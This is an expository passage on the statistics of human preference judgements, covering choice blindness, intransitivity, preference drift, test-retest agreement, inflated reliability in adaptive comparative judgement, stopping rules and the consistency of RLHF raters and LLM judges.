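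People can defend choices they didn't make. Wu had 50 people choose the better of two chatbot answers and then explain why. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. People didn't object in 91% of these cases, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. This may have more to do with memory than with preference, because people saw one unfamiliar text without the other beside it. Some also noticed the swap and kept quiet, as nine participants who never objected described it in a later questionnaire. But there is some evidence that such swaps affect taste. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) cites findings that, immediately after a swap, people like the substituted option more.

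If choosing has this effect during a search, random variation in people's choices can gradually shift their preferences. An owner might pick a warm photo almost at random, then see more warm photos and come to like them. The search would then settle on a warm photo that satisfied her, though a different first click might have led her to a cool photo she liked just as much.

### Do people really prefer in circles?

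No search could find the highest latent utility for a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, even if her preferences were stable. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that some people have circular preferences like these when choosing between specially designed gambles. He thought they compared the gambles on one feature at a time and ignored small differences. For example, someone might take the larger prize unless the chances of winning differed by more than 8 percentage points, and then take the better chance.

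| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $4.00 |
| B | 45% | $3.75 |
| C | 50% | $3.50 |

A person choosing between gambles may pick A over B and B over C for the larger prize, but C over A for the better chance of winning. The same could happen when people judge photos, if they don't notice small differences in brightness until those differences add up.

People don't make the same choice every time, so Tversky counted someone as violating transitivity if she chose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each more than half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober quote his view that inconsistent choices reflect "momentary fluctuation in the evaluative process". In *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), they reconsider his data and those of more than 20 other studies, and argue that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences is lacking.

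A person can have transitive preferences at every moment and still fail Tversky's test. Suppose she ranks three gambles in the order A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the remaining third. She then chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. This is Condorcet's paradox again, with one person's rankings at different times replacing the rankings of three readers.

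Changing preferences can't explain every cycle, though. Whenever she ranks A above B and B above C, she must also rank A above C. It follows that

P(A over C) ≥ P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1.

If a person's preferences fluctuate but are transitive at any given moment, her choices over time can still form a cycle, in which she usually chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. The rates of these three choices can average no more than two thirds. For example, if she chooses A over B and B over C 75% of the time each, she must choose A over C at least half the time. Someone who also chose C over A 75% of the time would therefore have a cycle that fluctuation alone can't explain.

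Replications have mostly weakened Tversky's case for intransitive preferences. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications of his gambling task and say that early ones supported him but later research cast doubt on the evidence. According to *Risky decision making*, recent attempts didn't reproduce the pattern he reported. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, note that his statistical analysis didn't allow each participant to have a different true order of preference. Some people may still have cyclic preferences, but these seem too rare and weak to be the main worry for a search.

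A judge's answers can be hard to use if her preferences change during the search, because the answers can form a cycle even when her ranking at each stage is consistent. Suppose her ranking of three photos changes from A, B, C to B, C, A and then to C, A, B. If the program asks about A and B at the first stage, B and C at the second, and C and A at the third, she will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Asking about all three pairs again in quick succession would help to show whether her preferences are circular or she has changed her mind.

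### Why drift does more harm than noise

Collecting more answers reduces the effect of noise. Suppose the owner prefers a warm photo to a cool one but picks the warm one only 70% of the time. The majority of five answers will be right 84% of the time, and the majority of 15 will be right 95% of the time.

Suppose she changes her mind after ten answers, and picks the cool photo 70% of the time in the next five. There is still a 72% chance that most of the 15 answers will favour the warm photo. On average, it takes ten new answers to cancel the ten old ones, so the more answers the program has collected about her old taste, the longer it takes to adjust.

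A Gaussian process that assumes a fixed utility has the same problem. Its uncertainty shrinks as answers accumulate, even if the older answers no longer apply, so the search may stop trying the cool photos just as she starts to want them.

Old judgements have less lasting effect in interactive evolution, because they matter only through the candidates that survive in the current generation. If the owner starts picking cooler photos, their settings spread straight away. But if the population has already lost all its cool photos, she has to wait for mutation to bring them back. Takagi claims that fluctuating judgements have little influence on breeding, but the simulations behind this claim kept the target fixed, so it may not hold when a person's preferences change.

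Bogunovic, Scarlett and Cevher (2016), in *Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, model steady drift by mixing a little of a new random function into the utility after every question:

next utility = √(1 − ε) × current utility + √ε × new random function.

The number ε sets the speed of drift. The correlation between the current utility and the utility k questions ago is (1 − ε)^(k/2). With ε = 0.05, the correlation falls to 0.60 after 20 questions and 0.36 after 40. Under such drift, any method's total regret provably grows at least in proportion to the number of questions, so the average loss per question never shrinks to zero, whereas it can if the utility is fixed.

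Occasional changes of mind are less damaging. *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) studies searches among K options with T comparisons, in which the judge's preferences go through S different periods and are fixed within each. If the program knows S in advance, the paper's method has regret that grows as √(SKT), ignoring logarithms, which is the best possible rate. Four periods then double the bound compared with one. If S is unknown, the method's bound grows as S√(KT), and four periods quadruple it.

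These results measure losses over the whole search, whereas someone editing a photo cares mainly about the last picture. *ANACONDA* (2022) gives an example in which one option is best for the first half of the time and another for the second half, so keeping either one throughout is wrong half the time. The photo's owner needs a picture that suits her when she stops, so her latest answers are the most relevant.

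### Discounting old answers

Bogunovic and colleagues tested two ways to reduce the influence of old data. One discards all the data at regular intervals and starts again. The other discounts old data gradually by multiplying the correlation between any two observations by (1 − ε)^(k/2), where k is the number of steps between them. On artificial and real data, gradual discounting did better than restarting, and both did much better than treating old and new data alike. Their programs received noisy scores rather than a person's comparisons, but the same discounting would work in a model of comparisons.

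Discounting older answers loses useful information when the judge's taste hasn't changed. Suppose the weight of each answer halves with every five new ones. In the example of the owner who changes her mind after ten answers, the weighted tally after 15 would lean slightly towards the cool photo, which she now prefers. But if her taste had stayed the same, the program would never have the equivalent of more than about 14 equally weighted answers, however many she gave. Someone also has to choose how quickly the weights shrink, and 20 or 30 answers are too few to estimate that rate well.

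Forgetting works best with fresh exploration, according to *PEARL* (2026). In one test, 75% of simulated users changed their preferences rapidly over three rounds of training and then kept the new ones. By the tenth round, the method's average reward was 3.6 points higher than that of a greedy alternative that explored less. The test left out drift that never stops, on the grounds that real preferences eventually settle. That may be reasonable for many people, but a test on simulated users can't confirm it.

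### Helping judges to remember and explain

Ou and colleagues suggest several changes to what the judge sees, though they didn't test any of them. A timeline would let her save and revisit earlier results, which might help her judge new candidates by a steadier standard and worry less about losing a good one. The program could also tell her whether it was exploring or refining, so that she wouldn't take a strange candidate as a sign that the search was failing. And it could highlight what had changed between versions, which might have drawn the artist's attention to the back of the wheel.

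If loss aversion is real, keeping an old favourite in view may make the judge cling to it. One could test this by showing some people a timeline and hiding it from others, then asking everyone to compare their early favourites with their final results, without labels.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested letting people correct a program's view of what they want. They had 450 people choose between responses to moral dilemmas and 449 choose between films, with 20 choices each. A language model had generated ten features that might matter in each case, such as emotional depth in films. After each choice, some participants saw three statements about what the program would infer from it. They could either keep or remove each statement, or choose from five levels running from "prefer to skip" to "love".

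The program then looked for feature weights θ that explained the choices, with an added penalty of

(μ/2) × ‖θ − θ̄‖²,

where θ̄ contains the weights implied by the person's corrections and μ sets how much they count. The table shows the effect on the accuracy with which the program predicted choices that it hadn't used for fitting. The last column shows how much people preferred the corrected summary of their tastes to the uncorrected one, where 0 would mean no preference.

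| Task | Type of correction | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Preference for corrected summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | Keep or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 |
| Moral dilemmas | Five levels | +2.3 | +0.64 |
| Films | Keep or remove | −0.7 (not significant) | +1.07 |
| Films | Five levels | +2.6 | +1.37 |

Corrections helped in three of the four cases, mostly when the program had few choices to learn from. In the fourth, people clearly preferred the corrected summary even though it didn't improve the predictions. People may like a description they helped write, so their approval is weak evidence that it is right.

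The experiments also didn't involve a change of goal, and typical sessions lasted only 10 to 14 minutes. The method still seems well suited to the artist who switched from wanting fewer polygons to wanting a better-looking model. He could have told the program about the change directly, instead of waiting for his new scores to outweigh the old ones. The method would help less if he hadn't noticed the change himself.

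## Measuring consistency and testing the result

Someone running a search can ask the judge some questions twice to test whether her preference is stable. The results are easy to misread, because even a judge whose preference never changes will contradict herself fairly often.

### Asking the same question twice

Suppose the photo's owner prefers version A to version B, and picks A with probability 0.76 each time she sees the pair. She picks A twice with probability 0.76², or 0.578, and B twice with probability 0.24², or 0.058. She therefore gives the same answer both times in only 63.5% of cases, although her preference is stable.

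The calculation also works backwards. If her test–retest agreement is a, and every pair is equally hard for her, she picks the version she prefers with probability

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

An agreement of 68%, as among the chatbot users who repeated their comparisons, gives p = 0.8 if every pair is equally hard, which is rarely the case. A judge who is certain about 36% of the pairs and tosses a coin for the rest would also agree with herself 68% of the time. Asking everything three times wouldn't distinguish her from a judge with p = 0.8 on every pair, since each would give three matching answers 52% of the time. With four answers the figures are 44% and 41%, a difference that hardly justifies the extra questions. It's easier to ask a judge how strongly she prefers the version she picked.

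Companies could use repeated questions to check the people they pay to compare chatbot answers, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose. In their model, an annotator considers a share η of the questions carefully and answers the others at random. Even when she is careful, she has to guess on a share δ. Her expected agreement with herself is

½ + η(1 − δ)/2.

An agreement of 86% could mean that an annotator is careful on 90% of the questions but has to guess on a fifth of those, or that she is careful on 72% and never has to guess. The method can identify careless annotators only if δ, the share of questions on which a careful annotator has to guess, is known. Liu and colleagues expect δ to be small. That seems optimistic for matters of taste, because the chatbot users' 68% agreement would require a δ of 0.64 even if all of them had been careful every time. The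 usual alternative is to have an expert check the annotator's work. On three of the four datasets they examined, this would take 100 to 500 checks per annotator, because so many of the pairs were closely matched.

The timing and layout of the repeats can help show why answers change. In the table, the owner starts with a 76% preference for one photo in every pair. The position bias doubles the odds that she picks the photo on the right, and the drift reverses 30% of her preferences by the end of the search.

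| Cause of changed answers | Repeated soon, same sides | Repeated soon, sides swapped | Repeated at the end, sides swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Noise and position bias | 64% | 58% | 58% |
| Noise and drift | 64% | 64% | 55% |

Tiredness could also lower agreement at the end. Asking a late question twice within a few minutes would help distinguish tiredness from drift, since a tired judge contradicts even her recent answers.

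Telling 64% from 55% reliably takes more than 500 repeats of each kind. A study with many participants can collect that many, but one person editing a photo can't, so the direction of her changes is more useful to her. If noise is the only cause, she is as likely to switch from the warm photo to the cool one as the other way round, with a probability of 0.76 × 0.24 in each case. Six changes would all go the same way by chance only once in 32 times, so that result suggests drift. A similar test works for position bias. When the sides are swapped, a changed answer means that she picked the same side twice, and noise alone would make left and right equally likely. At 64% agreement, it takes about 16 repeats to get six changes.

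The program should choose the repeats at random. If it repeats only the surprising answers, most will change just by chance. For example, an owner who picked B by mistake has a 76% chance of picking A the next time.

Someone who repeats a comparison may also remember her first answer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, people rated how similar two chatbot answers were. Repeats came at least 12 items after the original, with the two answers in swapped positions. Each person also saw two pairs of identical texts, which received the top similarity score in 46 of 48 ratings, so people were evidently paying attention. Pairs of identical photos would be even more useful in a preference search, because only position could make someone consistently favour the right-hand one.

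### Counting cycles

Cycles offer a check on consistency that needs no repeated questions. The owner compares every pair among n photos, and the program counts the groups of three in which she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If there are d such cycles and n is odd, Kendall's coefficient of consistence is

ζ = 1 − 24d / (n³ − n).

The maximum number of cycles is (n³ − n)/24, so ζ ranges from 1 with no cycles to 0 with the maximum. Seven photos need 21 comparisons and can produce up to 14 cycles. If the owner's choices contain three cycles, ζ = 1 − 72/336, or about 0.79.

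The program can count cycles from each photo's number of wins alone. In any group of three without a cycle, exactly one photo beats both of the others. A photo with s wins does this in s(s − 1)/2 groups, so the sum over all photos is the number of groups without a cycle. Seven photos form 35 groups of three. If they have 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 1 and 0 wins, the sum is 10 + 10 + 6 + 3 + 3 = 32, which leaves three cycles.

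A single slip can produce those three cycles. If the owner has a clear ranking but accidentally picks her fifth-best photo over her favourite, each of the three photos ranked between them forms a cycle with that pair. If she instead reverses two neighbours in her ranking, no cycle appears. Kendall's coefficient is therefore sensitive to rare, serious mistakes and can miss the much more common confusion between photos that are nearly as good as each other.

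A value of 0.79 is also less impressive than it looks, because someone who tossed a coin for every answer would average 8.75 cycles among seven photos, a ζ of 0.375, and would produce three or fewer cycles about 3% of the time. The software described in R Documentation's *circular {eba}* reports both the observed number of cycles and the number expected under random choice. It can also run the test by simulation, which is advisable with only seven photos because the usual approximation may be inaccurate for fewer than eight items.

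At about seven seconds per comparison, the 21 questions would take two and a half minutes. An ordinary search won't answer them as it runs, because it rarely asks about all three pairs in a group of three. The last few candidates are a poor choice for the test because they tend to be so alike that cycles among them reveal little about whether the owner knows what she likes.

### When the choice of pairs inflates reliability

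Schools and exam boards use comparisons to grade essays, and a long dispute among their researchers is a warning to anyone who picks questions adaptively. In comparative judgement, as they call it, teachers repeatedly choose the better of two essays, and a program fits Bradley–Terry scores to their answers. The program usually reports a reliability coefficient,

R = (V − E) / V,

where V is the variance of the estimated scores and E is the average squared standard error. The coefficient estimates how much of the spread in scores reflects real differences. In a 2009 trial with 357 design portfolios, which Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes, the spread was about 4.45 times the typical error, so R was 1 − 1/4.45², or 0.95.

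The trial used adaptive comparative judgement, which pairs pieces of work that have done about equally well so far. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, reported an even higher reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays compared by 23 judges. In 2015, Tom Bramley of the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment used simulations to show that adaptive pairing could inflate these figures. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, reported coefficients above 0.8 from random data, where no real differences existed.

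Adaptive pairing can make random answers look consistent, because it leaves out the comparisons most likely to reveal the randomness. For example, if a judge compares four equally good essays by tossing a coin, A might beat B and C might beat D in the first round. An adaptive program then pairs essays with the same record, so A meets C and B meets D. However the coin lands, the four answers fit a ranking without contradiction, with one essay that won twice at the top and one that lost twice at the bottom. If the program had paired A with D and B with C, there would have been a one in four chance that D beat A and B beat C. The answers would then have formed a circle, and all four essays would have had equal scores.

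Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, looked for the same effect with real English essays. With adaptive pairing, the reported reliability was 0.97. When judges compared every pair in a subset of the essays, the corrected figure was 0.82 (later revised to 0.84). A separate study with non-adaptive pairing gave 0.70 (later revised to 0.72). A coefficient of 0.97 means that 3% of the spread in scores is error, while 0.84 means 16%, about five times as much. The adaptive study had the higher corrected reliability, but its scores matched the chief examiner's marks slightly less well than those from the non-adaptive study.

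The method's defenders accepted the criticism and changed the algorithm. Kimbell recounts that the company running it had also noticed a problem when two teams of judges ranked the same essays for the International Baccalaureate. Each team's reliability was about 0.95, but their rankings correlated at only 0.64. In 2018 the company's researchers, Rangel-Smith and Lynch, recommended that the program stop pairing the closest essays. The original version aimed for a gap of 0.67 on the Bradley–Terry scale, which gives the better essay odds of two to one. They proposed a minimum gap of 1.5 to 2.5, with at least 15 rounds at the lower figure or 12 at the higher before anyone trusted the reliability coefficient. Bramley agreed that a gap of 1.5 and 15 rounds would remove the inflation, but asked whether adaptive pairing was still worth it.

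A rough calculation supports his doubt. The information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the better essay's chance of winning. A pair whose true scores differ by 0.67 provides 90% as much information as an evenly matched pair, while a gap of 1.5 provides 60% and a gap of 2.5 only 28%. If the essays' true scores have a standard deviation of 1.9, which Bramley considers realistic, randomly chosen pairs average about 50%. The safer versions therefore have little or no advantage over random pairing. Adaptive pairing helps more when quality varies enormously. With a standard deviation of 6.6, the highest Rangel-Smith and Lynch considered, random pairs average only about 17%.

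Another response is to keep the adaptive pairs but estimate the scores differently. Programs usually shrink extreme scores with a small penalty, and Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, found that the most common penalty works badly with adaptive pairing. That penalty depends on the share of comparisons an essay has won, so it hardly affects the best essays, which win only slightly more than half of theirs when they are repeatedly compared with other good essays. A better penalty adds a small fraction of a win and of a loss between every pair of essays, which restores some of the comparisons that adaptive pairing left out. In simulations with 100 items and 20 rounds, it was the only one of four penalties that reduced the bias effectively under adaptive pairing. Hamilton and Tawn also propose a correction that estimates the bias by simulation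 and removes most of it.

Preferential Bayesian optimisation also picks its questions adaptively. The prior of its Gaussian process pulls extreme scores towards the average, which gives some protection, but only if the program has a realistic estimate of the noise. A simple safeguard is to set aside a few questions about random pairs and check how often the model predicts the answers correctly. If the owner picks the better photo 80% of the time, even a perfect model will predict only 80% of the answers correctly.

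### Lucky winners

Even if the scores are unbiased, the highest one is probably too high. Suppose the true quality of 16 photos varies with a standard deviation of 1, and the owner's rating of each includes a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Her ratings then have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The largest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-rated photo will score about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5 above average.

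Only half of the variance in her ratings comes from quality, so on average only half of the winner's lead comes from quality too. The photo is about 1.25 better than average, and the other 1.25 is luck. If she rated each photo four times and averaged the ratings, the error variance would fall to a quarter and the winner's expected quality would rise to 1.58. The best of the 16 photos is on average 1.77 above the mean, so no method of choosing can do better than that on average.

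The highest score among a set of candidates rises with the number of candidates, even when the scores carry no information about quality. Wu demonstrated this with preference models for chatbot answers. One was trained on comparisons in which a random half of the recorded choices had been reversed, which left no information about what people liked. For each of 200 questions, it then picked the answer it scored highest from up to 64. The scores it gave its picks kept rising as the number of answers grew, but a model trained on the original choices rated them no better than random picks. Smaller amounts of damage were hard to spot, since reversing 10% of the choices lowered the usual measure of a preference model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

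This problem is milder than over-optimisation, because a candidate that scored highest partly by luck is still the best choice on the available evidence. The mistake is to judge how good it is by the score used to select it.

### A fresh, blind comparison

The judge can remove the effect of luck in the selection by comparing the winner again, using answers that played no part in choosing it. She shouldn't know which candidate the search recommended, because she may favour it after spending half an hour on the search.

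Beating a random candidate proves little, as the exoskeleton trials showed, and so does beating the unedited photo. A better test is to compare the result with what the same person could have produced in the same time without the program, for instance by moving the sliders herself.

If the winner's true chance of beating its rival is 76%, ten comparisons are not enough to show that it's better. Nine wins out of ten would be convincing, since a coin would do as well only 1% of the time, but the winner has just a 27% chance of winning that many. With 20 comparisons, 15 wins would be convincing, and the winner has a 66% chance of managing it. But asking the owner the same question 20 times in a row isn't useful, because she will remember what she said. For a private photo, it's probably enough to ask her on a few different days, with the sides swapped, and if she keeps changing her mind, either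 photo will do.

If the result is for other people, the test needs new judges. The search will have adapted to the original judge's random errors and to her personal taste, and fresh answers from her correct only for the errors. New judges also make the statistics easier, because 20 people can each answer once, with no earlier answer to remember.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a test of this kind for a language model trained by reinforcement learning. Three people compared 150 pairs of answers, each with one answer from the model before training and one from after, shown in random order and without labels. With 150 pairs, the test measures the win rate to within about eight percentage points, enough to detect a clear improvement. But comparing the model only with its earlier version can show that the training helped, not that it helped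 more than another method would have.

### When to stop

Most preference searches end when the judge is satisfied, which makes lucky winners more likely. Suppose every version of the photo is equally good and the owner's impressions vary only by chance. She looks at one new version per round and stops if her impression is at least 1.5 standard deviations above average. Each version has a 6.7% chance of meeting that standard, so she has a 75% chance of stopping within 20 rounds with a photo no better than the rest. If the program shows her a version that meets the standard again a little later, and stops only if it meets the standard a second time, the chance falls to about 9%.

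Another rule is to stop when further questions no longer seem to help. A simple version stops once the favourite has beaten ten challengers in a row. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if a quarter of the challengers were better, a run of ten wins would still happen about one time in 18. A program can also stop when its acquisition rule rates the best remaining question as not worth the effort of answering. This uses everything the program has learned, but it can end the search too early if the owner's taste has drifted.

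In comparative judgement, where the aim is to score every essay, the program can stop when the scores are precise enough. *Adaptive Selection Algorithm and Standard Error Termination Rule in Comparative Judgement* (Gürel, Şahin and colleagues, 2025) tested standard error limits of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. Under the Bradley–Terry model without a prior, the standard error of an essay's score after m comparisons is at least 2/√m. These limits therefore require at least 25, 33 and 45 comparisons per essay, which is practical for a large team of examiners but not for one person with a photo.

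Stopping when the reliability coefficient reaches a target is riskier. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, recommend a coefficient of at least 0.8, instead of the customary 0.7. *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar*, from RM Compare, the company that now sells the adaptive algorithm, turns this into a stopping rule. It advises users to plan for about ten comparisons per item, watch the coefficient and continue only if it hasn't reached the target. But Rangel-Smith and Lynch found that adaptive pairing inflates the coefficient most in the first ten rounds, and advised waiting for at least 12 rounds. Users who stop as soon as the coefficient reaches 0.8 may be doing so because it is inflated.

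A budget fixed in advance avoids these problems because luck doesn't affect when the search ends. But it can waste the judge's time if she finds a good photo early, or end the search while the photo is still improving. If she just wants a nice photo, a sensible compromise is to let her stop when she likes, after a second look at her favourite.

### How consistent are people who rate AI?

Developers train and test chatbots on very large numbers of human judgements but seldom ask anyone the same question twice. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the most widely used preference datasets lack the repeated items needed to check whether people's answers are stable.

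Where researchers have checked, strong preferences seem more stable than weak ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had called one answer "much better" preferred it again three days later in 34 of 46 cases, or 73.9%, compared with 58.6% for slight preferences. With so few repeats, the gap could easily be due to chance. The researchers still used it as a reason to build and test their preference model on only the 291 strong preferences, leaving out 382 weaker ones.

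Repeat agreement also limits how accurately any model can predict people's answers. If noise is the only reason people change their answers, an agreement of 73.9% puts the highest possible accuracy between 74% and 85%. The lower figure applies if people are certain about some pairs and choose at random for the others, and the higher one if all pairs are equally hard. The researchers' model predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences correctly, so it may have anywhere from about 1 to 12 percentage points left to gain.

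Ratings of harm can be very inconsistent. In a study where people rated the harmfulness of seven pairs of similar prompts from 0 to 100, three pairs contained prompts that meant the same thing. For those three, a person's two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports a difference of at least 15 points in 35.7% of cases across all seven pairs, but this overstates the inconsistency because the prompts in the other four pairs differed in meaning, so people had good reason to rate them differently.

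Removing inconsistent raters can bias the results. In the same data, these raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful than consistent raters did, and leaving out the least consistent changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Consistent raters may just be stricter, and nothing in the data shows that their judgements are right.

Pooled judgements can look extremely reliable even if individual ones aren't. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertisements in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its judgements into random halves and found that the results from the two halves matched almost perfectly, with reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975. If a single answer has reliability r, the average of k answers has reliability

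kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.3, which is poor, averaging 90 answers is enough to reach a reliability of 0.975. Such a high figure is useful to a company that wants to know what its users prefer on average, but it is little evidence of whether any one of them would give the same answer tomorrow.

Language models that replace human judges are not perfectly consistent either. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran two of them repeatedly on the same pairs of answers and found that about 14% of verdicts would change on a second run. One of the two, GPT-4.1-mini, is now an old model. The models were more repeatable than the chatbot users, but repeatability does not show that a judge is good, because a model that always favours longer answers would be perfectly repeatable.

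Some checks are already routine in the better studies. *LLMAdBench* showed the answers in random order and included an attention question with a verifiable answer, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded people who failed attention checks. These precautions catch careless people and stop position from favouring one side, but they can't show whether an attentive person has a stable preference. Repeats can show this, and they need not add much work. The 75 repeats in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* made up only 7% of the judgements it collected.
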